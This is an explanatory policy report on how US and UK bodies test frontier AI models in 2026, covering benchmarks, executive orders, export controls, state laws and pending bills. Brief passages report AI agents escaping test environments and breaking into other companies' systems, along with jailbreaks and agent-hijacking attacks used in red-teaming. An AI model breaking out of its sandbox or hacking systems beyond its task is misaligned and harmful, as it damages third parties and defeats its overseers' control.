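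CAISI (2026) made the comparison more carefully when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included material that the developer could not have trained on. Some of the scores follow.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
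| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated overall ability | Nine benchmarks | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI based DeepSeek's hacking score on a subset of the challenges. The last row comes from item response theory, a method for marking school exams. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and sets the probability of success at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The abilities and difficulties are the values that best fit the actual results. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

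CAISI concluded from these scores that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable, but the gap varied a lot by subject. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, where most of the scores are too close to 100% to separate good models. It was much further behind at hacking, the ability the US government worries about most.

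The 2026 report also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result that Lutnick is unlikely to have wanted. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that CAISI considered a fair comparison on price and ability. In 2025 the headline finding had been that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones.

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fairly. It reported that no publicly available hijacking attack had worked on the model and judged it "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. The word "probably" is sensible because purpose-built attacks had done much better against Claude.

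### What section 3 of the June 2026 order sets up

CAISI has only a minor part in the newer channel. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge of section 3. The order required them to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, but did not mention CAISI.

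The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy stops attackers from learning what officials fear, but it also means developers see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may have trouble disputing a score. The process covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

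The NSA's director makes the decision for each model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still in development, under the voluntary framework that the order told the agencies to design.

The government gets access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, so two days would also satisfy the text. That release may come weeks before the public one. The Congressional Research Service worried that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would give spies an attractive target.

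The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give defenders time to prepare. For example, a power company that gets the model a month early can use it to find and patch security flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these models where appropriate. Early access to the best model on the market is worth money, but the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

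Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits the clause to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI who feared that licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. The clause is narrower than its reputation for ruling out licensing, because it only stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. They keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

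### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1, 2026. On August 3, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The White House had invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests on August 4.

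Two of those guests had recently disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then admitted that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A benchmark of hacking ability would not necessarily show whether a model would do such things without being told to, and nobody outside the process knows whether the framework covers that.

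No public version of the framework seems to have appeared since CBS News reported in September that there was none. Outsiders therefore know that the framework exists, is voluntary and measures hacking, but not where the threshold is or whether the NSA has designated any model.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had released Fable 5, for general customers, and Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic (2026) said that the US government, the UK institute and private firms had helped it red-team Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

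Then researchers at Amazon reported a possible jailbreak of Fable that extracted information about software security flaws, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. A person close to the company told The Irish Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

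Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, although the letter did not order it to switch the models off for Americans.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find.

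Outsiders cannot easily judge this because the government has not published its evidence. As a large investor in Anthropic, Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic made a strong general argument when it warned that no company could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. Gray Swan's contest supports that argument, since at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, although those attacks hijacked agents and did not extract prohibited information.

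Commerce first relaxed the order on June 26, exempting a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline up to June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

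### The legal authority for the order

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

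Lawyers doubted that these provisions were broad enough to support the order. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. A more basic question is whether letting a foreigner use a chatbot is an export at all. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so Anthropic releases neither. The bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

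The government could reply that access may leak the technology after all, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because skilled people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory could justify controls on certain outputs, but it poorly fits a letter that covered the models as a whole.

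The authority was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers, whom the order mainly affected. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court seems to have decided how far the authority extends.

### How voluntary the testing is

Developers are formally free to refuse testing. The agreements with CAISI are voluntary, Executive Order 14409 says it does not create a licensing requirement, and no company appears to have been penalized for declining a test. Anthropic let the government test its safeguards before launch, and their dispute began when officials wanted the company to hold back a model it had already decided to release.

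At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. At least one other developer had already limited a release at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 the developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners, and called this a "short-term step" towards wider release.

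US law still does not require developers to submit models for testing, but ignoring officials who object to a release is now risky, at least if the model is good at hacking. The threat may be weaker than it looks, because its legal basis is shaky and a company with the money and patience to sue might win. But the company would have to withhold its product from foreign customers during the lawsuit, which few could tolerate for long.

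The threat may apply mainly to Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. If the administration decides which models stay online based on which developers it favours, a good test result offers little protection.

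Kessler told the hearing that the June letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. He did not produce an assessment, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed one. After this episode, a developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards has to consider that the findings could be used to support a licence requirement, even in a letter that cites no findings. That might make companies more careful before a launch, but it could equally lead them to give CAISI less access.

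Kessler also said the bureau had not put the letter through interagency review, because such letters don't need it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress will have to write such a process into law if the government wants to switch models on and off.

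### CAISI's money, directors and independence

CAISI's small size is an obstacle to giving its findings weight in such decisions. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8 published by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Dividing one year's budget by the roughly 40 evaluations the centre had finished by May gives $250,000 per evaluation, but the same budget also pays for its guidance and research.

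Leadership of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The center's newest name uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and the AP's coverage includes no answer from CAISI. The centre is still named on some public work, such as Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, but this is a poor substitute for official reports on particular models, like those on DeepSeek.

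Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please technology companies, or politicise decisions that affect cybersecurity and biological weapons. They have some basis for this concern, since NIST withheld one red-teaming report around the change of administration, reportedly for political reasons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, told the AP that she wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these institutions.

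Others argue that closeness to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is reasonable, since a body with $10 million and no permanent director has little independence worth protecting if nobody listens to it. The White House also makes decisions about frontier models within days, as it did in June, and it would make them better with CAISI's testers taking part than with only a report from a rival company's researchers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer would prefer a stronger tester.

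The two positions can be reconciled. CAISI could brief the White House every day and still publish its results with classified details removed, as it did for DeepSeek V4 even though the cost figures were inconvenient. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have changed a finding. But now that the reports are no longer published, outsiders couldn't tell if they did, so the end of publication seems more damaging than the informal reporting line.

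### Proposals for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists has published two plans for having other bodies assess models. Mingyan Liu's plan, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), addresses the June order. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation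 does.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor requires more time and money. A bigger weakness is that these centres work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of Anthropic or OpenAI, but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they are supposed to check. They could still catch technical errors, which is most of what Liu asks of them.

The second plan, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh, is more ambitious. They object that developers either test their own models or pick the firm that does. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, help fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which model. Auditors would then have less reason to soften bad findings, since they couldn't lose a client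 by reporting them. Garcia and Siegel Singh rely on private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies, which would make it harder to keep a government tester neutral.

The fee is the weak point, because companies that expect a bad audit can choose not to opt in. Congress could make audits compulsory, but the administration has resisted that. Publishing criteria for trusted partners looks like the easiest of these reforms, since NIST could do it without a new institution. None of these reforms would have stopped the letter to Anthropic, because Commerce sent it under export law, which gives outside assessors no role. Kessler's bureau did not need sign-off even from the Pentagon.

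## US state laws and the bills before Congress

No federal statute requires developers to test frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish how they handle their models' dangerous abilities, and Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. Several proposals in Congress would let the government keep a model off the market, but none has become law.

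### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how the answer affects whether it releases the model, and how it uses outside assessors. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon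 of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and any information that would endanger security if published.

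California's duty to test is therefore indirect, because it comes from the company's own framework. If the framework promises that biologists will spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice out of every new model, the company breaks the law by skipping this exercise. Another company whose framework promises only an automated quiz complies by running the quiz. California sets no minimum standard for either test and no score that would stop a release.

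This gives companies a reason to promise less. The law partly offsets that by making companies publish their frameworks, so customers, journalists and competitors can see if one is weak. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whether publicity is enough to discourage weak promises probably depends on the company. A firm that sells to banks and hospitals has more to lose from a weak framework than one whose customers want a model with few restrictions.

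SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable. Such a small fine would give a company little reason to delay a major launch for a promised test, although the company might worry about the publicity of a lawsuit.

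### How New York's law lost its ban on dangerous releases

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that replaced most of these provisions with duties modelled on California's.

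California's legislature had already passed a similar rule, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess a model's potential for critical harm before using or releasing it, and later to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The two largest states to consider a direct duty to test have both ended up with a duty to publish and comply instead.

From January 1, 2027, the amended RAISE Act will require large frontier developers, again defined as those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has already opened registration for these companies.

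### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

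An audit addresses a gap in the other two laws. California's attorney general can punish a company for not running a test it promised, but only after learning that the test wasn't run. The company writes the published summary itself, and a whistleblower may never come forward. An auditor who visits every year can ask for the test records.

An auditor can confirm that a company ran its automated quiz on the right version of the model and reported the score honestly, without learning whether a better test would have found a more serious problem, as CAISI's purpose-built hijacking attacks did. Audits make companies' claims more trustworthy, but they improve the tests only if auditors can criticise the methods as well as check the paperwork.

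Outside audits may start sooner because of the White House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. No Act of Congress requires this, so a future president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules. The Illinois duty will last until the state's legislature repeals it or federal law overrides it.

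### The June draft that would have suspended state laws

The first major attempt in 2026 to override these laws was a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on June 4 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

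A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards, but the states could not have set stricter ones for developers. If Congress had passed the draft that summer, the three years would have run until 2029, after Illinois's audits are due to start.

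In exchange, the draft offered federal duties very similar to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks, and the draft defined a catastrophe using the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The maximum penalty was much heavier, at $1 million per day. A company that launched without a required safeguard and took 60 days to fix the problem could have owed $60 million, while California might treat the same lapse as a single violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

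The draft also included a role for private testers. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "independent verification organization" among its defined terms, and later bills have kept the idea.

### FRONTIER, from July to December

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), which leaves out most of the draft's other subjects. The bill would cover any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Federally licensed private verifiers would examine the largest developers, and the government would have 180 days to write the main rules.

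According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the bill's tiers class a developer as "large" if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Such a developer would have to publish a framework, register and undergo an annual independent audit. This is a better test than revenue alone, because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model long before it earns $500 million. It would still miss a laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue.

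The July bill gave the government emergency powers and limited its preemption to three functions, instead of everything to do with development. Trahan has since released a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that she is still talking to Obernolte, but that he has not formally joined the new bill.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main current proposals. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations and could block a dangerous model, but the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Without them, a private verifier would presumably have to rely heavily on the developer's own framework. The California law shares this weakness, and it doesn't provide for outside verification.

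### Government testers or private ones

Two newer proposals go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The table compares the three proposals, largely as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
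|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can stop a release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department, whose approval is required first |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

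The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test a model before the company releases it or uses it internally. The best argument for including internal use is the summer's incidents, in which models broke out of test environments and attacked other companies. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent an escape during development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs citing those break-ins as the reason companies should not write their own rules.

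Models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company whose agent hacked a stranger's server during a test could have to pay for the damage. CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people.

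Government testers can use classified knowledge and don't depend on developers for business, but it would be hard to recruit enough of them. Permanent teams inside every frontier company, testing each model before employees can use it, would need many times CAISI's present budget, and the same companies want to hire the specialists these teams would need. Staff who work in a company's offices for years may also adopt its views, a familiar worry about the examiners US bank regulators station inside large banks.

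Private verifiers could expand faster, since several firms already do this work. But if developers can choose their verifier, it still has a reason to be lenient with them. Federal licensing helps only if the regulator is willing to revoke a lenient firm's licence. Schiff seems to accept private staff if they are independent enough. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

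### Blocking a release or licensing it

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the SAFE and FRONTIER proposals would let the release go ahead unless the government intervened. This difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. A backlog under MONITOR would delay every release, including harmless ones, while under SAFE or FRONTIER a dangerous model might be released because nobody had finished examining it.

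Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They have a point, given that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But a licensing statute would at least tell a company in advance what it has to prove and who decides. Anthropic had no such notice before the department's unexpected letter arrived on a Friday evening.

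The proposals also differ in how soon they could take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Their complaint is fair, because CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was only about eight months behind the American frontier, so models as good as today's best could be widely available before the testing began. Still, a regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, and requiring tests that nobody is ready to run would help little. MONITOR's licensing system would also depend on a regulator that does not yet exist, and the July version of FRONTIER allowed 180 days for the main rules alone.

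### The Senate talks and the bill that one objection stopped

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September, according to a Reuters report recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

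The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own principles. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) presents them as seeking a federal role in testing. It would therefore be hard to win over the Democrats most involved with an agreement that leaves testing entirely to private firms.

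Other senators tried a faster route, in which the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. On September 29, 2026, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. This was probably the bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Solender (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

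Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed mandatory review a year earlier, in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department run a testing programme that included red-teaming and classified tests. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part, and fine those that did at least $1 million a day. If one senator objects to such a bill, the leadership can still schedule an ordinary vote, but it must be willing to give the bill days of floor time.

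### One national rule or many

The practical case for a single federal rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a strict development rule in Illinois affects customers in Ohio who never voted for it. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the July FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." Trahan's office also argued that the federal government could implement transparency and auditing standards better than the states.

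So far, companies can comply with the patchwork of state laws fairly easily. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company can meet both states' usual incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The argument against a patchwork would become much stronger if states began to prescribe particular tests. For example, a company could not obey both laws if one state required developers to publish their test questions and another required them to keep the questions secret.

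Opponents of preemption mostly point to Congress's record. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent audits and set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

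States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them, which is why CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as "laboratories of democracy." By 2029, for example, Congress could look at a year of audits in Illinois and see whether they found anything. The June draft would have stopped those audits before they began.

A federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws alone seems the best of these options for now. It leaves the patchwork in place, but it avoids a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. Under the SAFE AI Act, that gap would last up to 18 months if the Act displaced state laws on the day it was signed. The approach has some Republican support. Maloy, the only Republican among the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, said the Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

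### Where the bills stand

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. The proposals on frontier testing had got no further by December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 4; its lead sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Referred to House committees on July 23; still pending there in September |
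| FRONTIER Act, revised | Released by Trahan without Obernolte's formal backing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of December 2; not yet introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Mandatory-review bill, probably Hawley and Blumenthal's | Stopped by one objection on September 29 |

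Any bill this Congress has not passed lapses when it ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. A Democratic majority should help Schiff and Trahan get hearings, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its provisions would not take effect until July 2028, the year Illinois begins requiring audits.

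## The UK AI Security Institute, which tests without statutory power

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, has about eight times CAISI's budget but no more legal power. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. AISI describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not an independent regulator. Ministers gave AISI its task, and no Act of Parliament defines it, so they could widen or narrow that task, or close the institute, without passing a law.

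### What AISI can ask for and what it cannot compel

AISI may ask a developer for anything it thinks useful, including an unfinished model, a version without safeguards, or details of how the safeguards work, but the developer may refuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. AISI also cannot delay a release, whatever it finds. Most government testers are in the same position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, almost none of the evaluation bodies there can act on their findings.

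AISI does not seem to want to be a regulator. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It offered to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, much as NIST does.

Voluntary cooperation at first gave AISI extensive access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, recalls Anthropic's September 2025 statement that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations never released to the public, and internal security information. A statute would probably not list all of these.

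A year later, AISI lost access twice in one month. First, Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Ruberry (2026) reported on September 9 in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test. AISI eventually got access to Mythos 5.1 and included it in its published tests, but only after launch.

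The US government caused the second loss. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. Although the request had no force in British law, AISI had no legal right it could invoke against it.

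### One test, from access to report

A test begins when the developer gives AISI access to a model, often with its classifiers turned off. Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. AISI tests without them for the same reason CAISI tests models without safeguards.

AISI tests models' cybersecurity capabilities with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. AISI grades the exercises by difficulty, from non-expert to expert, and averages the model's success over several runs. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

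These scores also depend on how many tokens (pieces of words) AISI lets a model use. It allowed up to 2.5 million per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. A model that fails to solve a problem within 2.5 million tokens might solve it within 20 million, so scores from runs with different limits aren't comparable.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through on its own. AISI's comparisons of models can be useful to governments without access to unreleased models. On hacking, it put the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. CAISI's slightly longer estimate for DeepSeek V4 covered several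 subjects, not only hacking.

Testers also run uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it, because a high score does not show that a model would help an amateur. Suppose 100 volunteers with no training in biology have to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. Half can use only the internet, the other half can also use the model, and experts mark the plans without knowing who had which. If 10 of the 50 without the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with it, the model has apparently raised the success rate from 20% to 40%. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so a doubling in a study this size is only just distinguishable from chance. Larger studies are more precise but slow, and a better model may be on sale before the results are in.

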